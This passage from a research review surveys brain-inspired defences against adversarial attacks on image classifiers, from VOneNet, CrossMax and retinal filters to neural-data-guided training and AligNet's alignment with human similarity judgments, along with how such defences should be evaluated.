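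AutoAttack can run on a VOneNet. In *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, Su and Kempe (2023) put the VOneNet front end on a small three-layer network, trained it on CIFAR-10 and attacked it at 8/255, eight times the largest budget in the 2020 VOneNet tests. They used projected gradient descent with 10 averaged gradients, and the version of AutoAttack for networks that contain randomness. They also tried the same noise on random filters, and replaced the V1 filters with a scattering transform, a fixed mathematical decomposition of the image into wave patterns that uses no neural data.

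| Network | Ordinary images | Gradient descent, averaged | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 filters, neuron-like noise | 58.7 | 9.5 | 27.6 |
| V1 filters, no noise | 64.4 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Random filters, neuron-like noise | 68.3 | 0.1 | 11.3 |
| Scattering transform, plain noise | 56.3 | 20.7 | 39.8 |
| Adversarial training | 58.1 | 31.5 | 26.2 |

The 9.5% score is slightly below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten categories, but standard networks fall to about zero at this budget. Su and Kempe called the robustness slight but genuine. The scattering transform did about twice as well with similar accuracy on ordinary images, which suggests that the benefit comes from combining a fixed bank of filters with noise and doesn't depend on copying monkey neurons.

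AutoAttack is supposed to be the harder test, but it left every noisy network with higher accuracy than plain gradient descent did. The lower figure is the better estimate, because an attack that succeeds within the budget proves that the adversarial example exists. A likely weakness, which *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) points to, is that the randomised version of AutoAttack contains only gradient attacks, which masking can defeat. In that study, ordinary classifiers with an added front end lost only a few points of accuracy under a basic 50-step attack, but an attack that got around the masking succeeded almost every time. A good AutoAttack score for the seven excluded models would therefore not have shown that they were robust.

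The robustness of the ImageNet VOneNets at standard budgets is still undecided, since Su and Kempe used smaller images and a much smaller network. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) avoids this ambiguity by leaving the noise out of its models on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Attacks on these models can't fail because of randomness, but the models also lack the component that contributed most in 2020.

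### A defence inspired by eye movements

Even when a person stares at one point, their eyes make tiny involuntary jumps called microsaccades, which are thought to stop the image from fading. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, suggested that microsaccades also make vision more robust, because the brain classifies a stream of slightly different views instead of a single frame.

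Fort and Lakshminarayanan's network receives four copies of an image, at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels. Each copy has random noise, a small random shift and slight changes in contrast and colour. The network also combines its layers' predictions by voting. They had found that when an attack makes the final layer classify a dog as a car, most earlier layers still classify it as a dog.

Averaging the votes would allow one badly fooled layer to decide the result. Suppose three layers give "dog" and "car" the scores (4, 1), (3, 1) and (0, 20). The average is 2.3 for dog and 7.3 for car, so the network would choose car. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's rule, CrossMax, first subtracts each layer's highest score, which gives (0, −3), (0, −2) and (−20, 0). It then subtracts the highest score for each class, which changes nothing here, and takes a middle-ranking score for each class. With the median,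 dog scores 0 and car scores −2, so the network chooses dog.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories, under AutoAttack's randomised version at 8/255. The best figures on the RobustBench leaderboard were then 73.7% and 42.7%, from networks that, unlike theirs, had needed adversarial training. Attacks on the new network also tended to produce changes that people could recognise, such as features of the target animal, which they took as a sign of better representations.

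Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retested the defence in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They trained it with its published code and got 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. A stronger attack designed for this defence, with the same perturbation budget, reduced accuracy to 10.9% and 13.6%.

The cause was gradient masking. Because the network draws new noise every time it runs, its loss jumps between nearly identical images, and a single gradient is a poor guide to where an adversarial example lies. CrossMax made the gradients even less useful, and part of its apparent protection came from this effect. An attack that accounted for both problems found many adversarial examples that AutoAttack had missed. The recognisable changes were also misleading as evidence of robustness. Robust networks often have gradients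 that people can interpret, but networks that aren't robust can have them too.

The first version of this re-evaluation wrongly reported accuracy near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the error to a bug. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round applied the 8/255 limit relative to the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake, and the figures of 10.9% and 13.6% come from their corrected version.

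Fort also tested a stronger model that used all 54 layers of a ResNet-152. In preliminary results, it kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 within the proper budget. An unprotected network would do worse, but no good evidence remains for the original 48%.

Fort also objected that some successful attacks should not count because they change what people see too. At a lecture, most of the audience, choosing from a short list of categories, classified an attacked image of a house as a road and an attacked image of the sea as a mountain, as the network had. The demonstration used only two tiny images and a short list, so it can't show how often attacks change what people see. But if this is common, robust accuracy at 8/255 underrates networks that make the same mistakes as people.

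### Simulating the retina

Light reaches the brain through the retina, where electrical connections called gap junctions link neighbouring photoreceptors. Yue, Zhang and colleagues, in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, simulated this as a grid with one photoreceptor per pixel. The voltage V of each cell changes according to

c · dV/dt = −g(V − E) + Σ h(Vⱼ − V) + I

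where c is the cell's capacitance, I is the current produced by light, the term with g is leakage towards the resting voltage E, and the sum runs over neighbouring cells with voltages Vⱼ. The constant h is the strength of the gap junctions. If one cell's voltage is much higher than its neighbours', current flows out of it until the difference shrinks, so isolated specks of noise fade. The simulation runs for 300 milliseconds, and each cell's peak voltage becomes a pixel in the image that goes to an ordinary network.

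On grey versions of CIFAR-10 images, with perturbations limited to about 8/255, three networks with this filter kept between 44% and 68% accuracy under projected gradient descent. Adding random black and white pixels to the training images raised this to between 69% and 85%, close to the 89% that an unprotected network reached without any attack. Two of the three networks passed 80%, well above the 73.7% that led the RobustBench leaderboard in 2024. However, Yue and colleagues created the attacked images using the network without the filter and then passed them through the filter, so the attack did not take the defence into account.

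When Yue and colleagues rewrote the filter so that gradients could pass through it, it no longer protected the network from the attacks. They argued that the original set-up is still realistic because the cortex sends no feedback to the retina. That may be true of the brain, but someone attacking a network can calculate gradients through all of it, including the filter. The high scores measure resistance to an attacker who doesn't know about the filter, which is much easier to achieve than resistance to one who does.

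For comparison, *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) tests a design that isn't based on biology. The design adds random noise to each image and then applies a bilateral filter, a standard image-processing tool that smooths an image while keeping edges sharp. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of about 8/255, this raised a convolutional network's accuracy under a standard attack from 0.2% to 36.5%. Accuracy fell to 18.9% when the attack averaged its gradients over the noise, so nearly half of the apparent gain came from unreliable gradients.

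The remaining gain is still useful, because the combination did better under the averaged attack than the sum of the gains from the filter alone (1.2%) and noise alone (12.0%), much as V1 filters and noise did in VOneNet. Stalder and colleagues explain this geometrically. Around any image there are regions where the network gives the wrong answer. Random noise tends to push an attacked image out of a thin region but not out of a large, compact one. A filter pulls the attacked image back towards the original, which helps unless the wrong region comes very close to the original. Each method therefore works in some cases where the other fails.

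### Foveation and recurrence

The fovea, the centre of the retina, records fine detail, while vision away from it is blurrier and less colourful. In *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, Shah and Raj (2023) imitated this by blurring and greying each training image more with distance from a chosen fixation point. Networks trained on these images were up to 25% more accurate on attacked and corrupted images than networks trained on the originals.

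*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar idea into the architecture. In every block of the vision transformer, each patch combines information from three scales. A small decision layer then either selects the patch for self-attention or passes it to the next block unchanged. A penalty during training keeps the share of selected patches close to a target.

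With a target of one half, the network needed 34.57% fewer operations than DeiT-S, a standard small vision transformer, and classified slightly more ImageNet-100 images correctly (81.9% against 80.9%). It was also more accurate under all 12 attacks that Akkaya and colleagues tried, by an average of 27%, without adversarial training. The robustness is harder to verify than the reduction in computation, because a yes-or-no decision has no useful gradient of its own and an attack has to allow for that.

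People also move their eyes, but this network selects all its patches in a single pass. *FoAViS* (2026) lists the biases that a network would probably need to look around as people do: sampling that gets coarser away from the point of fixation, a memory that joins successive glimpses, and an eye-movement policy learned from many tasks.

Joining glimpses over time requires recurrence, in which a network feeds its own activity back into itself. Lappalainen (2026), in *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, tested recurrence on collision detection in simulated scenes, using models that included a recurrent network wired according to a map of the connections in a fly's visual system. Recurrence improved robustness to white-box attacks in RAFT, a network that estimates motion, and information from earlier moments helped against common corruptions.

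Copying the fly's wiring did not remove adversarial examples. The attacks reversed a simple motion signal in the input, as does reverse-phi, an illusion in which a moving pattern that flips between light and dark appears to move backwards. Altering that signal directly caused mistakes, even without access to the network. A faithful model of a visual system may therefore reproduce that system's weaknesses, and some adversarial examples could predict illusions that biologists can look for in real animals.

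### What a credible test requires

The attacker must be able to use every part of the model, including any front end, and must allow for randomness and for steps that have no gradient. For a noisy model, testers should average more gradients per step until accuracy stops falling. Zhang and colleagues needed about 100 for the multi-resolution defence, while Dapello and colleagues used 10 for VOneNet. Ten may have been enough for VOneNet, which is a different model with a different kind of noise, but rerunning the attack with more would be a simple way to check.

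Testers also need evidence that their attack can find adversarial examples when they exist. They can retrain a model's last layer so that every image must have an adversarial example nearby, and then run the attack. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with the attack from the original evaluation of the multi-resolution defence, it succeeded only 60% of the time, which showed that the attack was too weak before anyone had built a better one. Attacks can also have bugs, so after their own mistake, Zhang and colleagues saved the attacked images and used a separate program to test them against the original images and the defence.

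The perturbation budget should match those in other studies, with results reported at several sizes. VOneNet looked about as good as adversarial training at 1/255 and below on ImageNet, but much worse at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 under averaged gradient descent.

Even if a model passes all these tests, its biological parts may not be the reason. To find out, researchers need to replace each part with a plainer one that has a similar function, as Su and Kempe did with the scattering transform, and compare the two versions at similar accuracy on ordinary images.

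## Training networks to match brain recordings

Neuroscientists can describe the filters of V1 neurons well enough for engineers to build them into a network, as VOneNet does, but no one has a comparable description of IT. Engineers can instead use recordings from IT, or any other visual area, by training a network to respond to images much as that area does. The human-like bias then comes from the training targets, and the architecture can stay the same.

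### The combined loss

The network still has to learn its ordinary task, so the training loss has two parts:

L = L_task + λ · L_brain

L_task is the usual classification loss, −log p. L_brain measures the mismatch between one layer of the network and the recordings, for images that the animal or person saw. λ sets the balance between the two losses. If λ is zero, the network trains only on the classification loss, and if λ is very large, it matches the recordings at the expense of the labels.

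The classification loss and the brain-matching loss can use different images. At each step, the network processes a batch of labelled photographs and a batch of images from the brain experiment, and the training program adjusts the weights to lower the sum of the two losses. Both losses depend on the layers up to the matched one, so weight changes that improve the match also affect classification. The trained network works without the recordings.

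L_brain can compare similarity structure, as RSA does, so units need not correspond to electrode sites. But RSA's rank correlation is unsuitable for training because ranks change in jumps, which leaves no gradient to follow. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) changes smoothly. It starts by subtracting each unit's average activity over all the images. For every pair of images i and j, it then multiplies their activities unit by unit and adds up the products, which gives a table K(i, j) for the network. The same steps give a table B(i, j) for the brain. CKA measures how well the tables match:

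CKA = Σ K(i, j) · B(i, j) / √(Σ K(i, j)² · Σ B(i, j)²)

The sums run over all pairs of images, and a value of 1 means the tables are proportional. Suppose a layer has one unit, whose activities for a dog, a lizard and a bus are 1, 0 and −1, and a single recording site gives 1, 1 and −2. The numerator is 9 and the two sums in the denominator are 4 and 36, so CKA is 9/√144 = 0.75. The unit, unlike the site, responds differently to the dog and the lizard. If training changes the unit's activities to 0.5, 0.5 and −1, CKA rises to 1.

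### Recordings from monkey IT

Activity in IT predicts very accurately which objects primates will recognise, so it is a natural target for training. Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, recorded from electrodes implanted in the IT of six macaques. They then adjusted all of a network's weights so that its late-stage representation matched the recordings, as measured by CKA, while preserving its accuracy at recognising objects.

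Three of the macaques provided data for training and the other three for testing. A network could match peculiarities of the particular neurons near the electrodes, so resemblance to an animal not used in training is better evidence that the network has learned something general about IT. The tests also used two sets of images with different statistics.

Dapello and colleagues varied the training conditions to produce 30 networks that resembled IT to different degrees. The more IT-like networks made errors more like people's on individual images and were more robust to adversarial attacks. But the attacks were very weak. They used projected gradient descent with a budget of 1/1020, which is a quarter of one brightness step and a sixteenth of the 4/255 common in ImageNet tests.

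The improvements carried over to images with different statistics, but not to object categories missing from the IT training set. This seriously limits the recordings as a source of inductive bias, which should also help with objects that were not in the neural data. The recordings seem to have acted partly as extra training data about particular kinds of object. Dapello and colleagues called for larger neural datasets, which would cover a wider range of objects. It is still unclear whether enough recordings would produce a general bias.

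### Whether random targets work as well

Adding a second goal to training can help a network even if the goal has nothing to do with brains, because the network then has less freedom to fit accidental patterns in its training images. Engineers call methods with this effect regularisation, and many of them, such as penalising large weights, are far cheaper than recording from a monkey's brain.

*Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Federer and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-100 while matching its first stage to V1 recordings. The network became more accurate and more tolerant of wrong labels in the training set. But similar improvements appeared when they replaced the recordings with random numbers that had similar statistics, or paired the recordings with the wrong images, so the brain data may have supplied only a useful kind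 of noise.

Jain and colleagues tested whether matching several areas at once would do better. They trained a network called CORnet-Z on CIFAR-100 and matched three of its stages to recordings from 166 neurons in monkey V1, 88 sites in V4 and 168 sites in IT. Their loss extends the formula above to three brain terms, each with its own weight:

L = L_task + λ(V1) · L_V1 + λ(V4) · L_V4 + λ(IT) · L_IT

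They ran each version with 10 random starting points and tested it on 19 kinds of image corruption, such as pixelation. They compared three ways to measure the mismatch between the layer's responses and the brain's. DCCA finds combinations of units and of recording sites that rise and fall together. InfoNCE is low when the layer's response to an image is closer to the brain's response to that image than to its responses to others. VICReg makes the two responses similar while keeping each unit's response varied across images and discouraging units from duplicating one another.

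Matching all three areas improved accuracy on only four of the 19 corruptions with VICReg, two with InfoNCE and none with DCCA. DCCA produced significant gains only when matching IT alone, and only for pixelation and JPEG compression. Randomising the brain data had no effect on the InfoNCE network, a mild effect on the VICReg network and a strong effect on the DCCA network. Some of VICReg's improvement therefore came from real neural information. All the networks were weak to begin with, at about 45% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-100 images.

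### Guiding networks with human brain scans

Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran a more informative set of controls in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains scans of brain activity, measured in small blocks of tissue, from people looking at thousands of photographs. The main results come from the person with the cleanest data, though three others showed a similar pattern.

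That person had seen 9,841 different photographs, too few to train a classifier, and none came from ImageNet. So Shao and colleagues first trained a separate network, called a neural predictor, for each of seven brain regions to estimate how that region would respond to any image. The regions were V1, V2, V4, LO (which processes shape), VO (selective for objects), PHC (where selectivity for scenes begins) and TO, the temporal-occipital area. They froze the predictors and used them to guide the training of seven ResNet-18 classifiers, one per region.

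Each classifier has a shared body, which turns an image x into features z, and two output layers. One output layer classifies the image, and the other, n, tries to reproduce the predicted brain response g(x). Training minimises the average of

−log p + α · ‖n(z) − g(x)‖²

where the second term adds up the squared differences between the two responses, and α has the same role as λ. The target here is the response itself, whereas CKA compares only similarities between images. Before testing, Shao and colleagues removed the brain output, so an attacker faces an ordinary ResNet-18.

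The classifiers learned 50 ImageNet categories, chosen to resemble the photographs shown in the scanner. Under projected gradient descent attacks, all seven guided networks lost less of their accuracy than the unguided one. Guidance from V1 and V2 helped least, and about equally. V4 helped more, LO, VO and PHC helped more than V4, and TO helped most. The order was the same under AutoAttack and three other attacks, and when a captioning program used the networks' features. It also held on CIFAR-100, though the benefits were smaller. Randomness is a common cause of masked gradients, and these networks have no random component, so their results are easier to trust than those for noisy front ends.

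Three controls tested whether the benefit was generic regularisation:

- One network learned to match a predictor with random, untrained weights. If a second output layer were enough to help, this network would have improved.
- Another received real V1 predictions, but for a different image from the one it was classifying. Its targets had the statistics of brain activity and no information about the image.
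- A third received TO predictions mismatched in the same way.

All three were about as easy to fool as the unguided network. The guidance helped only when the predicted response belonged to the image, which rules out the explanation that undermined the earlier V1 results.

The controls don't prove that the information has to come from a brain. A predictor is a trained network, so guidance is a form of distillation, and another informative teacher might work equally well, but none of the controls used one. The differences between regions are better evidence that the source matters, since all seven predictors had the same design and learned from the same photographs. But TO, which gave the best results, also had the cleanest scanner signal and the most accurate predictor, as Shao and colleagues point out, so part of its lead may reflect measurement quality. Its lead in object recognition is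 also surprising because TO is best known for responding to motion, although other researchers have linked it to three-dimensional shape.

Networks guided by later regions also had a stronger shape bias. The loss of guided networks rose less steeply around each image, which leaves an attacker less to exploit. To check whether this smoothness explained the effects of guidance, Shao and colleagues trained five unguided networks with stronger penalties on large weights, which made them comparably smooth. They then tested all the networks on adversarial examples built to fool the plain network. The guided networks resisted these better than equally smooth unguided ones, which suggests that they make different mistakes from ordinary networks. This is weaker evidence of robustness, since a real attacker could target the guided network directly.

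### Why guidance might work

One popular explanation involves spatial frequency, which is how rapidly brightness varies across an image. Researchers measure it in cycles per image, the number of light-dark alternations across it. Low frequencies show the coarse layout and high frequencies show fine detail such as fur. Adversarial changes often exploit fine detail, so a network that relied on coarser information might be harder to fool.

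People rely mostly on a middle band of spatial frequencies to recognize objects. In 2023, Subramanian and colleagues found that noise severely harms human object recognition when it falls between 28 and 56 cycles per image, but has little effect outside that range. This "human channel" is one octave (a doubling of frequency) wide.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested both ideas on the guided networks. They attacked each network at 4/255, kept the image changes that fooled it and measured how much of their strength lay in each frequency band. An attack can change an image only by a limited amount, so its changes should concentrate in the bands the network is most sensitive to and indicate which ones it relies on.

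| Frequency band (cycles per image) | Correlation between reliance and robustness gain |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (human channel) | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

A rank correlation of 0.98 is not enough to conclude that guidance works by teaching networks to use the human channel. The comparison included only the seven guided networks and a few controls, and several properties, including shape bias, increase from the V1 network to the TO network. Any of them would correlate strongly with robustness. To test whether frequency was the cause, Shao and colleagues had to change it directly.

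Shao and colleagues tried to make networks use a chosen frequency band by altering their training images. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position. Phase scrambling randomises the positions, which leaves the amount of each frequency unchanged but destroys the pattern it forms. The researchers scrambled every band except the chosen one in either 30% or 50% of the training images. For each condition, they trained five networks from different starting points and attacked them at seven perturbation limits from 1/255 to 7/255.

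Steering networks towards the human channel made them less robust, and stronger steering reduced robustness further. Steering towards low frequencies left robustness unchanged or improved it modestly. Steering towards both bands, as guidance does, made networks less robust than ordinary ones. In a reverse test, scrambling only the human channel reduced robustness, but scrambling only the lowest frequencies reduced it more.

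The low-frequency effect was also too small to explain the benefit of guidance. In a comparison with matched training recipes, reliance on low frequencies shifted two to four times as much in the steered networks as in the guided ones, but one steered network did no better than any guided network and the other only equalled the one guided by LO. When Shao and colleagues compared the networks with brain scans using RSA, the steered networks were mostly no more similar to the brain than ordinary ones. Blurring or filtering the training images, which is more common than scrambling them, did not improve robustness.

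The filter used in the human-channel experiment needs checking. As described, it is centred at 4.5 octaves (2^4.5, or about 23 cycles per image) and is one octave wide, so it would preserve roughly 16 to 32 cycles per image, mostly below the human channel. Shao and colleagues report that the trained networks did rely more on the intended band, so the mistake may be only in the description. If the filter really was centred there, the experiment tested the human channel less directly than it appears to.

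Scrambling training images affects a whole network at once, whereas neurons in a single brain region prefer many different frequencies. A fixed layer that removes high frequencies has improved robustness in other work, but it also changes the gradients that an attacker uses, so the improvement may reflect gradient masking, as with VOneNet.

Shao and colleagues favour an explanation based on the geometry of the whole representation. A dog produces different activity patterns as it moves, turns or changes size. If a network keeps these patterns close together and far from those for cats, a small change to an image is less likely to change the network's classification from dog to cat. Preferences for certain frequencies would then be a by-product, because coarse shape stays stable as an object moves and fine texture often does not. As support, they cite the revised version of their first study,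 *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks*, in which copying only the coarse geometry of human representations was enough to reproduce the pattern of robustness gains. The explanation fits the evidence, but no one has yet shown which features of the geometry matter.

### How much robustness to expect

The way researchers report these gains makes them easy to overestimate. In their first study, Shao and colleagues divided each network's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on ordinary images. By this measure, a network that scores 80% on ordinary images and 20% on attacked ones gets 25%, while a network that scores 60% and 18% gets 30%, even though the second classifies fewer images correctly in both cases. The 2026 work reports the area under each guided network's curve of accuracy against attack budget, minus the unguided network's area. This is fairer,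 but it doesn't give the share of images that a guided network classifies correctly at an attack budget of 4/255.

Neither measure is comparable to the plain accuracy that ranks defences on RobustBench, such as the 73.7% that adversarial training had reached on CIFAR-10. The guided networks also had only 50 categories to choose from, a much easier task than choosing among ImageNet's full 1,000. Their results are good evidence that brain data can make a network more robust than an otherwise similar one, but not that it can replace adversarial training.

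Matching neurons may also improve robustness only up to a point. Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, found that neurons in the monkey visual system are about as sensitive to adversarial changes as units in adversarially trained networks. A network that copied those neurons perfectly would probably be much more robust than the networks of Dapello and colleagues or Shao and colleagues, but perhaps no more robust than adversarially trained ones. If people are more robust than their individual neurons, the extra robustness may come from how the brain combines many neurons or from looking at an object for longer, and a loss that matches average responses in one area would capture neither.

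## Training networks on human similarity judgments and attention maps

A recording from V1 or IT captures one stage of vision, whereas a person's judgment that two objects are alike reflects the whole visual system and what the person knows about the objects. Researchers can collect millions of these judgments online and use them as training targets, much as they use neural recordings.

An early study, *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017), fitted weights for the features of trained networks to people's similarity judgments. The reweighted features explained nearly twice as much of the variance in the judgments as the original features did. This gave psychologists a better model of human similarity judgments, but it left open whether a more human-like representation would also help a network perform better on its task.

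A network trained to classify ImageNet photographs must separate tabby cats from the other 999 categories, but its loss doesn't require tabbies to be closer to other cats than to raccoons. Networks that learn to match photographs with captions have a similar gap. Once two groups of images are far apart, moving them further apart or rearranging them barely changes the loss. Training therefore shapes a representation's local structure, meaning which images are close neighbours, much more than its global structure, meaning how broad groups such as animals, food and vehicles relate to one another. Human similarity judgments could supply information about this global structure.

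### Changing global structure without losing local structure

Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, tested this on trained networks, including several versions of CLIP. They kept each network's weights fixed and learned a map from its representation x of an image to Wx + b, where W is a square matrix and b is a vector. The simplest way to fit the map is to maximize the probability of people's odd-one-out choices in THINGS, computed with Zheng and colleagues' exponential formula, while penalizing large entries in W.

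This "naive" map matched human judgments better but damaged the representation. The THINGS judgments use only one image per object, so most triplets compare very different things, such as a beetle, a bus and a lamp. The judgments contain almost no information about how two photographs of huskies differ, so a map fitted to them can blur that difference. Only 12.2% of ImageNet validation images kept the same nearest neighbour after the naive map was applied.

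Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore designed the gLocal (global-local) transform, which minimises

(1 − α) · L_global + α · L_local + λ · ‖W − wI‖²

L_global is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the mapped representation gives to the human choice. L_local helps preserve each image's close neighbours. For each ImageNet image, it converts the similarities to all the other images into probabilities, with close neighbours getting most of the weight, and penalises the map for changing those probabilities. In the last term, I is the identity matrix and w is the average of W's diagonal entries. This term pulls W towards wI, where the map only rescales and shifts the representation. The constants α and λ set the balance between the three terms.

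The table shows results for one large CLIP model. Five-shot accuracy is the share of images that a simple classifier labels correctly after seeing five labelled examples per category, averaged over several datasets. The anomaly detection score measures how well the model spots images that don't belong to a known category, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Representation | Human choices matched (%) | Nearest neighbour kept (%) | Five-shot accuracy (%) | Anomaly detection |
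|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.7 | 100 | 67.7 | 90.2 |
| Naive map | 60.1 | 12.2 | 47.6 | 92.8 |
| gLocal map | 60.1 | 76.3 | 69.9 | 95.2 |

The two maps match people equally well, but their five-shot accuracies differ by 22 points, so a high alignment score doesn't guarantee a useful representation.

The gains were largest where global structure matters most. In the Entity-13 test, a classifier learns 13 broad groups from a few examples, then must classify images from subcategories missing from those examples. The gLocal map raised this model's accuracy from 65.3% to 71.9%. On the most fine-grained datasets, two other CLIP models lost 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Networks trained only on ImageNet labels improved on the broad-group tests but hardly at all elsewhere, perhaps because their representations lack the concepts people use to compare objects.

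As a control, Muttenthaler and colleagues replaced each human answer with a different one. The map learned from these altered answers either had no effect on the network or made it much worse, so the benefit depends on the content of the human judgments.

### How AligNet works

A linear map can only stretch, rotate and mix what a network already represents. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) instead retrained whole networks. Their method, AligNet, uses human judgments from THINGS to correct one network, the teacher, and then uses the teacher to produce a much larger training set. The larger set is needed because THINGS has so few images that a powerful network trained on it directly quickly overfits and forgets earlier skills, as Lampinen and Greff (2025) explain in *Teaching AI to see the world more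 like we do*.

**Step 1: fit the teacher.** The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, a vision transformer that Google trained on images with captions. Its weights stay frozen, and the researchers fit a map Wx + b on top, as in 2023. But this time the target includes people's uncertainty. Almost every THINGS triplet has a single answer, which doesn't show whether other people would have agreed. To estimate this, Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model named VICE to all the answers. It gives each object a mean and a variance on every dimension. They drew 50 sets of values from it, calculated the three choice probabilities for each set and averaged them. The map then minimises the average over triplets of

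Σ p · log(p / q) + λ · ‖W − wI‖²

where p stands for the three human probabilities, q for the teacher's, and the sum runs over the three possible pairs. The first term is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

Suppose people choose the three possible answers to a triplet with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. A teacher that gives exactly these probabilities has a loss of zero, and one that gives 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 has a loss of 0.23. If the target were only the most common answer, the loss would be −log 0.5 = 0.69 for the first teacher and −log 0.8 = 0.22 for the second, so training would favour the overconfident one. With the map, the teacher's agreement with human choices on THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, where the ceiling is about 67%.

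In the second step, the teacher labels new triplets of images. It processes all 1.28 million ImageNet training images, and a standard algorithm groups the mapped representations into 500 clusters. Each triplet has two images from one cluster and one from another. The clusters come from the teacher's representation, so this step needs no category labels. The teacher then calculates the three pairwise similarities in each triplet. Muttenthaler and colleagues made 10 million triplets this way and found that more did not help.

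Students trained on completely random triplets did consistently and substantially worse at learning new categories from one example. Triplets built from ImageNet's category labels worked as well as those built from clusters. Three random images usually have little in common, so a random triplet contains little information about what makes two things alike.

**Step 3: train the students.** Distillation then passes the similarities to other networks, the students, whose weights are all free to change. The loss is the average over triplets of

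Σ t · log(t / s) + λ · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where t stands for the teacher's three probabilities, s for the student's, θ for the student's current weights and θ₀ for its weights before this training. The second term keeps the student close to its old self, which limits forgetting.

Before calculating s, the program divides the student's similarities by 100. Similarities of 300, 200 and 100 become 3, 2 and 1, which gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Without the division, the first pair would get a probability of practically 1, and the probabilities could not reflect any uncertainty. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (2025), this tuning takes several orders of magnitude less computation than training the networks from scratch.

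### Agreement with people

Lampinen and Greff give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision networks pick the cat, because they rely more on superficial features such as texture and the colour of the background.

To find out where such disagreements arise, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a set of odd-one-out judgments, called Levels, from 473 people. Coarse triplets show images from three different categories, fine triplets show three images from the same category, and boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another. Five people judged each triplet, and a network's score is the share of triplets on which it matches the majority.

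On the coarse triplets, the students scored about 36% to 57% before AligNet training and 66% to 69% afterwards. The table lists four students of the same size that had learned in different ways. The third column is a control in which the researchers distilled the teacher's original similarities without the human-fitted map.

| Student's original training | Before | Teacher without human data | AligNet |
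|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels (ViT-B) | 36.1 | 56.2 | 67.7 |
| Writing captions (CapPa) | 43.0 | 53.6 | 66.1 |
| Matching images and captions (SigLIP) | 46.9 | 51.7 | 68.5 |
| Unlabelled images (DINOv2) | 57.4 | 49.4 | 68.6 |

The human data clearly helped, since all four students gained at least 11 points over the control, and DINOv2 got worse without the data. The scores exceed the human figure of 61.9%, but this doesn't mean that the networks are more human-like than people. The human figure compares one person with the majority of the other four, whereas the network only has to predict a majority answer, which is easier to predict than any one person's.

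The students improved less on fine triplets. Most started between 41% and 58% and ended between 59% and 62%, below the human figure of 65.9%. DINOv1, an earlier self-supervised network, stayed at 62.9%. On boundary triplets, networks trained on labels were already near 90%, and AligNet brought all the students to about 93% or 94%.

The students' uncertainty also became more human-like. On coarse triplets, people take longer when the choice is hard. Before training, the spread of a network's three probabilities was almost unrelated to people's response times (correlations between −0.01 and 0.18), but after training the correlation was about 0.5.

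The training changed the representations as intended. Images from the same everyday category moved closer together, and images from different broad groups, such as an owl and a truck, moved apart. In the network trained on ImageNet labels, lizards had been near some plants and fruits that shared their texture, colour or background. Afterwards, they were near other animals.

Training on captions alone had not solved the problem. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested two general-purpose Google models from 2025 that accept both images and text. Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the majority human choice on 55.0% of coarse triplets and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 61.3%, better than most of the untuned vision networks but worse than every AligNet student. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so these figures are weak evidence about the current gap.

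### Better recognition, and how much of it comes from people

AligNet students also did better on ordinary vision tasks. One-shot classification involves training a simple classifier on a frozen network's representations, with one labelled image per category. Across four networks and ten datasets, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. The largest reported gain was on a set of pet breeds, where DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate. The students also improved on all four BREEDS benchmarks, which test whether a classifier trained on some breeds of dog, for example, recognises other breeds as dogs.

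Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. ImageNet-A consists of "natural adversarial examples", which are unaltered photographs selected because networks tend to misclassify them. Higher accuracy on them therefore isn't evidence that a network can resist an attacker who changes pixels. Muttenthaler and colleagues quote survey figures in which an adversarially trained vision transformer got 8.8% of ImageNet-A right, while an ordinary one got 11.3%. The AligNet version of ViT-B still got only 15.2% right.

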